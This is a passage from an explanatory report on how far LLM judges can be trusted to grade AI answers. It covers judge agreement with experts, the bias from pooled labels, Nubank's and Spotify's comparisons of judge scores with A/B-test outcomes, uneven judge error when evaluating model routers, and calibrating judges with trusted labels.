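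Qwen3-14B came close to this. With neither aid, it passed 59% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones. Opus passed 69% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones, so it could often recognise a wrong answer from the text alone. But on questions about comparisons between materials and trends over time, its kappa was at most 0.09, against 0.90 and 0.92 when it was given the correct answer. Those questions require medians for groups of cells from hundreds of papers, which no model could work out from the question.

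An answer that a model writes from memory is likely to sound plausible to a judge model that learned similar things. Qwen3-14B wrote the memory system's answers and, as a judge, passed 67.9% of the wrong ones. Qwen3-8B wrote none of them but passed 91.3% of the wrong ones, so judges' preference for their own text can't be the whole explanation.

The retrieved passages didn't help much because there were at most eight of them, about 2,400 words in total, and a median can depend on hundreds of papers. More surprisingly, they hardly helped with questions about a single paper. Opus passed 35.0% of wrong answers to those questions without the passages and 30.0% with them. A typical paper reports several cells, including the best one and others made for comparison, so an answer that takes its figure from the wrong cell still matches something in the paper.

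Asking the judge again wouldn't catch these mistakes either. When Opus regraded 300 answers with neither aid, 97.3% of its verdicts stayed the same.

Judges show the same weakness in other subjects, as with the fluent but wrong medical answers in the Gemma 4 study. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from a test of whether judges could identify sound research proposals. Measured against expert labels, Llama-3.3-70B passed every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the judge then rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals.

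### The best system's mistakes were the hardest to catch

With neither aid, Opus passed 46.6% of the database system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from systems that only searched papers. It therefore estimated the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, above the true 52.6%. An answer calculated from a database probably looks more precise and complete than one pieced together from passages, even when the database query was wrong.

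Seeing the queries and their results helped. Opus noticed queries that calculated a mean instead of a median, and filters that mixed two kinds of tin-based cell. It still passed 26.0% of the wrong answers. The published rates show what would happen if Opus decided which of the database system's answers a cascade should accept:

| Per 100 answers | Accepted | Accepted but wrong | Right but escalated |
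|---|---|---|---|
| Opus sees only the question and answer | 66 | 22 | 8 |
| Opus also sees passages, queries and results | 52 | 12 | 13 |

A third of the accepted answers are wrong in the first case and nearly a quarter in the second, where more right answers also go to the strong model unnecessarily. When given the correct answer, the judge passed just 0.8% of wrong answers, but a cascade that already had the correct answer wouldn't need a model to answer the question.

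One 14-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers, and a stronger model might make subtler mistakes. Opus also graded answers in batches that mostly came from a single system, so its verdict on one answer may have affected the next. Six of the key's 755 computed answers depend on suspiciously high efficiencies, at least some of which come from cells tested in indoor or dim light. Removing those questions left every tau unchanged.

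### Where judges do match people

Judges have a much better record when a reference answer is available. Han and colleagues tested 54 models in *Judge's Verdict*, and half roughly matched the human annotators' average kappa of 0.80. Each judge scored an answer against the reference twice, with the two texts swapped the second time, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then calculated the judge's kappa with each of the three annotators separately. A judge counted as human-like if its average kappa was within one standard deviation of the human average.

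The best judges were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, two open models from 2024, each with a kappa of 0.81. More capable models scored lower. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.73 and a chat version of GPT-5 had 0.72, and neither met the standard. Comparing an answer with a reference is mostly a reading task, so a model doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself.

A reference doesn't make every cheap judge reliable, since the judge still has to read carefully. Llama 3.2 1B had a kappa of 0.005, which is no better than chance. Qwen3-14B missed the human standard with 0.71, similar to its 0.67 on the perovskite answers. On those answers, it passed 10.3% of the wrong ones even though its prompt contained the correct answer and the margin of error.

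In the perovskite study, a program could also do this job. Each answer ended with its result in a fixed format, and the program compared that result with the key. The judges saw only the prose. A company that has such an answer key needs a judge only if the system's answers are too varied for a program to read.

### A legal exam with an official committee

References are less useful when a task has many acceptable answers and many ways to go wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions on the law and a two-hour written test in which candidates analyse a case. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish open model. The researchers compared the official examining committee's assessments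 of the results with an LLM judge's.

The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, and their earlier results on five past exams had looked fairly satisfactory. Neither predicted the result of the written test, which none of the models passed. The judge's evaluations often diverged from the committee's.

Karp and colleagues describe LLM judging as a comparison with a reference answer. That comparison is enough to check a number, but a legal judgment can closely resemble the reference and still cite the wrong provision or contain a gap in its reasoning. They list both errors among the models' weaknesses. They also point out that a court needs decisions that are always correct, while evaluations of LLM judges typically aim for correctness on average. The study covers only three models, all now old, and one sitting of one exam, so it illustrates how an LLM judge can fail but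 provides little evidence of how often current ones do.

### When the experts disagree too

There is no answer key for whether a research idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

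Getting labels that researchers agreed on took considerable effort. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher scored a set of proposals alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched those of researchers other than their partner only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence. The final set included only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and it limited how often any proposal appeared. This left 92 pairs with the estimated 77% agreement.

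Each label comes from one researcher, who can be wrong. If two researchers make independent mistakes at the same rate, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels. The 77% is also uncertain. For many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both.

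Fable 5's 60% is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because 19 models were tested. If all 19 had guessed at random on 92 independent pairs, the best score would be about 60% on average. But Fable 5's score rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, which is harder to explain by luck. The model also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

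That 69% implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. In those, both proposals answered the same question, and the models seem to have favoured whichever answered it more directly, despite an instruction in the rubric not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models improved by 17 points on these pairs. So the models again relied on something easy to see in the text, here relevance to the question, instead of the quality they were supposed to judge.

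Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each model's margin of error is about ten points either way, so the benchmark can't rank models that score close together. It also can't show which proposals would have led to better research, because the labels record only what researchers preferred.

### How pooled labels flatter a judge

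*TASTE* compares both models and people against the same kind of label. Many studies instead measure how well the judge agrees with a pooled label, usually the median or mean of several people's ratings, and then compare that figure with how well individual people agree with each other.

Suppose every billing expert grades a reply correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

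0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

The majority verdict of three experts is right more often, 89.6% of the time, because it outvotes single mistakes. Now take a judge that is also right 80% of the time. It agrees with the majority in

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8%

of cases. The judge appears to beat the experts by almost six points, although it is exactly as good as they are. Comparing a fourth expert with the same majority would also give 73.8%, and this is the fair baseline.

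He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this correction to three earlier studies of judges in software engineering. In one, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several raters and ordered scores. On how well a message explained the reason for a change, the results were:

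| Messages | GPT-4 against the pooled label | People against each other | One person against the rest, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The 200 most disputed | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The usual comparison, between the first two columns of figures, makes GPT-4 look better than people, especially on the disputed messages. The fair comparison puts it slightly behind people overall and shrinks its lead on the disputed messages from 0.24 to 0.06, which is within the margin of error. The remaining lead may come from the method, because GPT-4's pooled label included six people and each person's included only five. When He and colleagues used the same five people to identify disputed messages and to score both GPT-4 and the sixth person, the sixth person scored 0.04 higher, also within the margin of error.

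Looking only at disputed cases creates another problem. Raters necessarily show low agreement on cases selected because they disagreed, but an outsider's ratings need not be as far from the middle. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo led the human baseline by 0.43. He et al. then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to identify disputed summaries. The human had a similar lead, 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. Such a lead is therefore not evidence that a judge is better than people.

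The newer judges, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, showed no consistent improvement over the older ones, and all three fell short of the fair human baseline on the full set of commit messages.

*Judge's Verdict* largely avoids the pooling problem because its kappas compare each judge with one annotator at a time. A judge can still agree with individual annotators more than the annotators agree with each other, as four of its 54 models did. In the billing example, a judge that was always right would agree with each expert 80% of the time, while two experts agree only 68% of the time. A judge that followed the majority view and missed good reasons for dissent could produce the same pattern, and agreement figures alone can't show which kind of judge it is.

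A company that wants to claim its judge grades as well as its billing experts therefore needs several experts to rate the same replies separately. He and colleagues recommend at least four experts for the fair comparison, because with only three, pooling the other two ratings does little to remove individual mistakes. They also recommend keeping human reviewers for disputed cases, where even a fair comparison doesn't establish which verdict is right.

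## Nubank and Spotify: judge scores against user outcomes

An expert who approves a support reply can't tell whether the customer then got the refund or had to write again. A company can find out with an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to the old or new version of a system and compares what happens to them. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, ran such tests on ten versions of a support agent, and the versions with better judge scores also had more satisfied customers. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, by Schultzberg (2026) at Spotify, explains what a company would need to know before it could trust judge scores without an A/B test. In the paper's data on 183 changes to news headlines, a judge's scores had almost no relationship with readers' clicks.

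### How Nubank built its judges

Nubank's agent answers customers who want to know where their bank card is. Five judges, each GPT-4.1-mini with its own prompt, check its conversations. Each judge gives a pass or fail on one criterion: whether the agent handled a card replacement properly, collected a full address, checked the delivery data, kept its replies short, or resolved the case completely.

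Three operations analysts labelled between 90 and 888 conversations for each judge and explained their verdicts, with the majority deciding. A program then rewrote the judges' prompts, using GPT-5.1 to study each judge's mistakes alongside the analysts' explanations. Nubank measured accuracy on the 30% of conversations it had held back. The results for four of the judges were:

| Judge | Always giving the commoner verdict | First prompt | Rewritten prompt |
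|---|---|---|---|
| Card replacement | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Full address | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Short replies | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

Rewriting helped every time, but the delivery-data judge still gets more than a quarter of its verdicts wrong. The address judge's 88.9% accuracy is the best result but also the least certain, because it had only 90 labelled conversations, 27 of them in the test set. It judged 24 of those 27 correctly, and always giving the more common verdict would get 21 right. Nubank reports a margin of error of zero for this judge because five repeated runs gave the same accuracy. With 27 conversations, the real margin is about 12 percentage points either way.

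Nubank also checked whether other models gave the same verdicts with the same prompts. For card replacement, the kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0 to 0.75 after the rewrite. This suggests the rewrite made the prompt clearer, though models can agree and still be wrong.

### Ten versions compared with customer satisfaction

The first version of the agent could only search help articles and transfer customers to a person. Later versions followed a set routine, looked up deliveries, detected customer frustration, ordered replacement cards and wrote shorter replies. One version replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5. Each version started with 1% of traffic.

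Nubank tracked a satisfaction score and a self-service rate. The satisfaction score comes from a survey after the conversation and is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would warn others against it. The self-service rate is the share of sessions in which customers finish what they came to do without asking for a person.

The agent eventually scored 37 points higher in satisfaction and 29 points higher in self-service than its first version. The two versions with the largest drops in average failure rate as scored by the judges, 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gains in satisfaction. A version that barely improved on the judges' measure also barely improved satisfaction. Nubank concludes that its evaluations reliably predict production results.

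This is better evidence than most companies have, but it consists of only ten comparisons, and they aren't independent because each version built on earlier ones. Even if they were independent and had a correlation of 0.8, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.95. An agent that can order a replacement card will also get higher scores from both judges and customers than one that can't, so agreement on a change that large tells a company little about whether its judge would detect the effect of a smaller one, such as sending some requests to a cheaper model.

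The comparisons also leave out versions that the judges scored badly, because Nubank used the scores to decide which versions customers would see. Some of the rejected versions might have done well with customers.

The size of the effect varied widely between Nubank's products. For an agent that helps customers with overdue loans, the failure rate measured by the judges fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40 points. For an agent that answers questions about credit limits, two failure rates fell by 15.0 and 11.3 points and satisfaction rose by 4.5 points. The two agents have different judges, so a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other, but the first agent's results still could not have been used to predict the second's.

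### Simulated customers and a change of model

Nubank now tests new versions on simulated customers, played by a language model, before real customers see them. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared judge scores on simulated and real conversations for four versions of the card agent. The correlation was 0.74, and both sets of scores ranked five of the six pairs of versions in the same order. With only four versions, unrelated scores would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about a quarter of the time. Because both sets are judge scores, even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that they are related to customer satisfaction.

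The simulated customers were recognisably different from real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89% of real conversations, but in only 22% of simulated conversations.

Alcobaça and colleagues also report a change much closer to what a router does. Nubank wanted to replace GPT-5.2 with Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, in the card agent's successor. The judges' failure rates on simulated conversations were:

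| Criterion | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the right information | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Valid card replacement | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Retrieving the status | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

The average failure rate is 17.2% for GPT-5.2 and 20.9% for Qwen, so a company that looked only at the average would have kept GPT-5.2. Nubank instead revised Qwen's prompt, which reduced the status failures, and ran an A/B test. Self-service rose by 8.8 points (95% interval 8.0 to 9.7). Satisfaction changed by −1.2 points (−4.0 to 1.6), so a loss of up to four points remains possible.

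The prompt changed between the table and the A/B test, so the result doesn't prove the judges wrong. But it shows that whether a new model counts as a success can depend on which outcome a company chooses. Qwen clearly improved self-service but made no detectable difference to satisfaction.

### Why agreement on answers isn't enough

Most tests of a judge check whether it agrees with people about single answers or ranks a set of models as people do. A company deciding on a new router needs to know whether a change that raises the judge's score also improves user outcomes.

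Suppose the broadband company's judge agrees perfectly with its billing experts about which replies are correct. The company makes two changes:

| Change | Effect on judge's pass rate | Effect on share of requests resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop quoting wrong refund amounts | +5 points | +3 points |
| Stop misstating contract terms, with long legal explanations | +5 points | −1 point |

The judge scores every reply correctly, including the accurate legal explanations that customers give up reading. But the company can't tell from a 5-point gain in the judge's pass rate whether more requests will be resolved.

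Medicine has the same problem. A blood marker may be associated with survival across patients even though drugs that improve it don't make patients live longer. Researchers therefore compare drugs' effects on the marker with their effects on survival across many trials, and call a marker that passes this test a trial-level surrogate. Schultzberg applies the idea to software by treating each product change as a trial. He proves that a score can fully account for the outcome within every change and still be useless for predicting which changes help. A score can also predict which changes help without fully accounting for the outcome within each change.

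### Ship, test or reject

Schultzberg turns this into a rule for each new change. The company first sets the risk of a wrong decision that it will accept, say 10%. It then uses past changes, for which it has both judge scores and A/B results, to estimate how likely the new change is to help:

- Ship without an A/B test if the chance that the true effect on the outcome is zero or negative is at most 10%.
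- Reject without an A/B test if the chance that the true effect is positive is at most 10%.
- Run an A/B test in all other cases.

To calculate these chances, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects on the judge's score and on the outcome follow a joint normal distribution. The expected effect on the outcome is then a straight line:

expected outcome effect = average outcome effect + slope × (judge's change − average judge's change)

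His example is a support agent. On average, past changes raised the judge's pass rate by 0.5 points and the share of requests resolved by 0.05 points. The line relating the two effects has a slope of about 0.093, and the actual effects on the share resolved vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.22 points.

If a change raises the judge's score by 2 points, the expected effect on resolved requests is 0.05 + 0.093 × 1.5, or about 0.19 points. Given the variation around the line, there is about a 19% chance that the true effect is zero or negative, so the change needs an A/B test. If the score rises by 4 points, the expected effect is 0.38 points and the chance of a zero or negative effect is about 4%, so the company can ship the change. The cutoffs are a gain of 2.94 points for shipping and a drop of 3.02 points for rejecting.

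In this example, differences in the true effect on the judge's score account for 60% of the variation in the true effect on the outcome (R² = 0.6). This is a strong relationship, but under the rule only 14% of changes ship and 6% are rejected. The other 80% still need an A/B test. If the standard error of the judge's score is 2 points instead of 1, the limit for shipping rises to 5.18 points.

Noise in both measurements lowers the R² calculated from raw results. In the example, each A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points, as large as the spread of the true effects, and the raw results would give an R² of 0.24 instead of 0.6. Schultzberg subtracts the known noise from the observed variation to recover the true R². The relationship between Nubank's judge scores and user outcomes could likewise be stronger than it appears in the raw results.

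The rule also needs far more than ten past changes. In simulations with a 5% target, 20% of companies with 100 past changes ended up with a rule that shipped harmful or useless changes more often than the target allowed, compared with 6% of companies with 400 past changes.

The past changes must also resemble the new one. If a company analyzes small prompt edits and model replacements together, it may find a strong relationship between judge scores and user outcomes that exists in neither group. Schultzberg gives an example in which R² is 0 within each of two groups but 0.81 when they are combined, because one group has higher averages on both measures. Nubank's ten versions, which range from new tools to shorter replies, may have this problem to some degree. To validate a router, a company needs evidence from past model changes, since prompt edits could affect customers quite differently.

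### Judge error when comparing two systems

So far the example has assumed a judge that grades every answer correctly. A judge that makes mistakes adds a separate problem.

Let p_old and p_new be the true shares of good answers from two systems. If the judge has the same error rates on both, applying the pass-rate formula from the Gemma 4 study to each system and subtracting gives

judge's difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (p_new − p_old)

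As in that study, if the judge's error rates are the same for both groups, they only shrink the measured difference. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the measured difference is 0.85 times the true one, so a company that knows these rates can divide by 0.85 to recover the true difference.

If the error rates differ between the systems, two more terms appear. Let the multiplier use the judge's error rates on the old system. Then

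judge's difference = (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1) × (p_new − p_old) + (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) × p_new − (new specificity − old specificity) × (1 − p_new)

The last two terms are bias. The first arises because the judge passes good answers from the new and old systems at different rates, and the second because it does the same with bad answers. Neither depends on how many answers the judge grades.

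In Schultzberg's example, the true share of good answers rises from 63% to 65%. The judge's specificity is 0.95 on both systems, but its sensitivity is 0.90 on the old system and 0.87 on the new one. The judge's difference is

0.85 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 65 = 1.70 − 1.95 = −0.25 points

A real gain of 2 points looks like a small loss because the judge is 3 points less likely to mark a good answer as good when it comes from the new system. In a similar case, with a true gain of 1.6 points and 1,000 answers from each system, the judge scored the new system lower 58% of the time. With enough answers it would do so every time, because more data reduces random variation but not the judge's bias.

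If a company knows only that the error rates differ by at most three points, the true difference behind the −0.25 could be anything from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

### A four-point loss that looks like 0.4

Now suppose the broadband company compares its router with using the strong model for everything. The strong model's replies are good 80% of the time, and the routed system's are good 76% of the time. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on both systems, but its specificity is 0.80 on the strong model's replies and 0.70 on the routed system's.

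| Per 100 replies | Strong model | Routed system |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 80 | 76 |
| Good replies that the judge passes | 72 | 68.4 |
| Bad replies | 20 | 24 |
| Bad replies that the judge passes | 4 | 7.2 |
| Judge's pass rate | 76.0% | 75.6% |

The company loses four good replies in every hundred, but its report shows a loss of 0.4. If the judge had the same error rates on both systems, the report would show a loss of 2.8. The reported loss is 2.4 lower than that because the judge accepts extra bad replies from the routed system.

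If the company grades 10,000 replies from each system, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.2 points, and the company will conclude that the router doesn't reduce quality. With a million replies from each, the margin falls to 0.12 points, and the company will report a loss between about 0.3 and 0.5 points, which is still wrong by a factor of ten.

The judge wouldn't have to be especially poor for this to happen. Suppose the router sends 30% of requests to the strong model, which answers them as well as it answers everything else. The strong model then accounts for 6 of the 24 bad replies and the cheap model for 18. If the judge catches four fifths of the strong model's bad replies but two thirds of the cheap model's, its overall specificity falls to 0.70.

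The bias can also make a router look worse than it is. If the judge's specificity were 0.90 on the routed system's replies, the measured loss would be 5.2 points instead of 4, and the company might abandon a router that was worth having.

### How much judge error varies between systems

Judges may be uneven because they give familiar wording higher scores, share a model's mistakes or treat fluent prose as reliable, as earlier cases showed. Two studies measured this unevenness directly.

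In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judges grade answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions that had an answer key. For the judge Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. A value of 0 means the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, so Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. On maths the figures were 0.52 and 0.40, a gap that could be due to chance. A judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones can therefore be similar for two models in one subject and very different in another.

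*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) examines the decision companies make most often, whether a new version is better than the last. It compares 20 pairs of public versions of a coding agent. Three judges graded the agents' fixes for 250 software bugs, and the projects' own tests graded the same fixes. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, uneven judge error between the two versions had a detectable effect on the comparison. In eight, the judge's results showed a clear improvement that the test results didn't establish. The judges still ranked the agents fairly well overall, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79.

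Li also compared two customer-service agents on 155 tasks, using a program to check whether each agent had left the company's database in the right state. One agent scored nine points higher on this check. One of the four judges favored the other agent because that judge marked the better one down for a procedural habit that didn't affect the result.

On the coding tasks, judges accepted more of the failed fixes from more capable agents. If the same holds for a company's strong model, the judge will overstate the quality lost by using the router, the opposite of the error in the example with the 0.4-point loss. The company has to measure the direction of the error, using trusted labels for answers from both systems. *Who Drifted* detects a changed judge by rescoring a fixed set of old answers, but that method won't reveal this problem because the set contains no answers from the new system.

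### Headlines, informativeness and clicks

Schultzberg tried his method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. After removing tests with faulty randomisation or too few readers, he had 183 headline changes. GPT-4o-mini scored each headline five times from 0 to 100, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

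The corrected R² was 0.023, so the judge's scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. Noise in the two measurements can't explain this, because it should have reduced the raw R² only to about 68% of the true one. To ship without an A/B test, a change would have had to raise the judge's score by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The rule therefore sent all 183 changes to an A/B test, as it should when the scores are uninformative.

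However, Schultzberg asked the judge to rate how clearly the headline tells readers what they will get, without holding back the point to force a click. A headline that tells the whole story may give readers less reason to open the article. The test therefore shows that a carefully measured score can be nearly useless for predicting an outcome it wasn't designed to match, but it doesn't rule out that another judge could predict clicks.

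In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) used the same archive but had GPT-4o-mini predict each headline's click rate directly. The raw predictions gave 39% of the effect that the headlines had on real readers, and a flexible correction fitted to past results closed the gap. According to Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a straight-line correction failed, missing the human result by 3.8 standard errors. These results are more encouraging, but they concern the average effect, and Schultzberg's rule requires a prediction for each change. Headlines are also an unusually easy case because they are all short texts of the same kind. Nobody can check beforehand that a correction learned from old changes will hold for a new kind of change.

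### Other tests against A/B results

Dooskin (2026) tested whether LLM judges could pick the winners of 330 real A/B tests from screenshots of the two versions of a web page. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Gemini 3 Flash's picks agreed with the recorded winners at a kappa of 0.14. On the 150 tests with statistically significant results, kappa was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. A larger Gemini model did no better. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells such predictions, so these mostly negative results are more credible than a success would have been.

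The judges agreed with each other far more (kappa 0.74 to 0.88) than with the actual winners (about 0.2), so they would have passed Nubank's check that several models give the same verdicts. Fifteen human experts agreed with each other moderately (kappa 0.53) but predicted the winners no better than chance. Matching the experts more closely therefore wouldn't have helped a judge here.

Some judge scores do track outcomes. *A/B Agent* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores for proposed product strategies with results from online A/B tests. The correlation was 0.67 for the overall score and 0.74 for the correctness score. Given one strategy that helped and one that hurt, the overall score would rank them correctly 87% of the time. The results for Squoosh's web pages were very different, so a company can only find out whether its own judge tracks outcomes by comparing the judge's scores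 with its own outcome data.

Spotify uses LLM judges to choose which ideas to A/B test. It reports in *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* that only about 12% of its A/B tests end with a successful change going live, so discarding weak ideas early saves a lot of testing. But its teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because some other measure got worse, such as crash rates or the length of listening sessions. Offline evaluations had flagged none of these problems. A router could fail in the same way if the cheap model's replies were accurate but led to more customer phone calls.

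### Why randomised audits must continue

Once a company ships changes on judge scores alone, it stops learning whether the scores still predict user outcomes. In Schultzberg's example, the company runs A/B tests only when the judge's score changes by between −3.0 and 2.9 points. If changes with larger score gains stop helping customers, the results of the remaining A/B tests can stay the same. He proves that without further data, the company's observations are compatible with any failure rate among the shipped changes, from 0% to 100%.

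This could easily happen, because teams learn what the judge scores highly. Suppose developers discover that it gives higher scores to replies that restate the customer's problem, and start adding restatements everywhere. The changes would raise scores and ship without a test, even though they didn't help customers.

Schultzberg's remedy is to run A/B tests anyway on a random share of the changes that qualify for shipping. The share has to be random because results from only the changes that worried someone wouldn't be representative of the rest.

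In one simulation, a company considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, true gains of more than 2 points in the judge's score brought customers smaller and smaller benefits, and eventually harm. The rule for shipping changes was supposed to keep the share that were useless or harmful to at most 10%, but it rose to 31%, or about six changes per period.

| Monitoring | Simulations in which the company noticed | Useless or harmful changes shipped after the break |
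|---|---|---|
| Remaining A/B tests only | 1.7% | 59 |
| Random audits of 40% of shipped changes | 96% | 23 |

With audits, the company typically noticed the problem after three and a half periods and went back to testing everything. Auditing 40% of changes holds back few customers, because audited changes go live for most customers immediately and only a small group stays on the old version for comparison. A lower audit rate would also work, but the company would take longer to notice the problem.

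A company with a router can apply the same idea to customers. Say the broadband company handles a million requests a month, sending 70% to Haiku 5.5 and the rest to Opus 5.5, for a total cost of $3,810. Sending all requests from a random 5% of customers to Opus would add about $410 a month and reduce the saving from 68% to 65%.

In return, the company could keep comparing how often the two groups get their problems resolved. If the usual resolution rate is around 80% and each request comes from a different customer, a month's data would probably be enough to detect a difference of half a percentage point or more. Customers who write repeatedly would make the comparison somewhat less precise. The comparison doesn't use the judge's scores, so errors in those scores can't hide a drop in the resolution rate.

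## Causal Judge Evaluation and Trust or Escalate: correcting a judge with trusted labels

The broadband company in the last section's examples could correct its judge only if it knew the judge's error rates. To learn them, it needs trusted labels, which are verdicts from a source it has good reason to believe, such as billing experts or an answer key. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, December 2025) uses a small set of trusted labels to correct a judge's average score. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a small set to decide which of a judge's individual verdicts to accept.

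### How many labels a routed system needs

The simplest approach ignores the judge. Experts grade a random sample of replies, and the company reports the share they pass. To estimate a pass rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, it needs

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Estimating a pass rate near 90% to within 3 points at 95% confidence requires 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or 385, labeled replies. An expert who spends three minutes on each reply would need about 19 hours to label them.

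The sample has to come from the replies that customers received. If the router sends 70% of requests to Haiku, about 270 of the 385 replies will be from Haiku and 115 from Opus. The margin of error is then 3.6 points for Haiku alone and 5.5 for Opus. Getting both margins down to 3 points takes 385 replies from each model.

Measuring how much quality the router loses takes more labels, because both pass rates are uncertain. With 385 replies from the routed system and 385 from Opus answering everything, the margin of error on the difference is 4.2 points, too wide to establish a four-point loss. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes 769 replies from each. But the routed system already uses Opus for 30% of requests, so only the other 70% need comparing. If the company has experts grade both models' replies to a sample of the requests that the router sent to Haiku, then multiplies the difference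 in pass rates by 0.7, about 380 requests are enough for the same 3-point margin.

A judge can reduce these numbers by scoring thousands of replies that no expert reads. If its scores explain half of the variation in the experts' labels, the company needs about half as many labels. Kohli cites a proof that no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

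### Turning judge scores into expected labels

Causal Judge Evaluation starts by fitting a map from judge scores to trusted labels. Suppose billing experts grade a random 200 replies that the judge has also scored:

| Judge's score | Replies graded | Experts passed | Pass rate | Fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 20 | 9 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 70–79 | 40 | 30 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 80–89 | 60 | 57 | 95.0% | 93.6% |
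| 90–100 | 80 | 74 | 92.5% | 93.6% |

The method, isotonic regression, never maps a higher judge score to a lower expected label. The top two groups break that rule, probably by chance, so the method pools them and gives both their combined rate of 131 out of 140, or 93.6%.

The company then applies the map to all 10,000 of the week's replies. If 12% of them score below 70, 20% score 70 to 79 and 68% score higher, the estimated pass rate is

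0.12 × 45.0 + 0.20 × 75.0 + 0.68 × 93.6 = 84.0%

The experts passed 85% of their sample. The estimate is lower because the sample happened to contain too few low-scoring replies, which the company knows only because the judge scored every reply.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend a version that also uses the length of each answer, since judges often overrate long ones. They then correct for the average gap between the trusted labels and the map's predictions, measured on labelled answers held out from fitting. These steps improve the estimate of the average, but, as in the Chatbot Arena test, rescaling hardly helps a judge choose between answers to the same prompt.

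The map is uncertain, since a different set of 200 replies would have produced a different map. The researchers therefore resampled their data at random 2,000 times, refitted the map each time and built the confidence interval from the spread of the results. With 1,000 answers and 50 labels, uncertainty about the map made up about 90% of the total variance. Intervals that treated the map as exact contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time, depending on the amount of data. Intervals that included refitting contained the true value 93% to 99% of the time.

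### What the benchmark showed

The test used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and the five systems described earlier, including the one instructed to mislead. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, not from people. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.

When those averages were estimated from the judge's raw scores, the 95% intervals never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. The intervals were narrow because there were thousands of scores, but their centres were typically about 8 points off on a 100-point scale. Calibration reduced the typical error to about 2 points.

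Calibration mattered less for ranking the systems. With nearly all the prompts and labels for 5% of them, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly. Averaged over all sample sizes and label shares, it ordered 94% correctly, compared with 91% for the raw scores. Most of that gain came from including answer length. The ranking test was fairly easy because four of the ten pairs include the misleading system.

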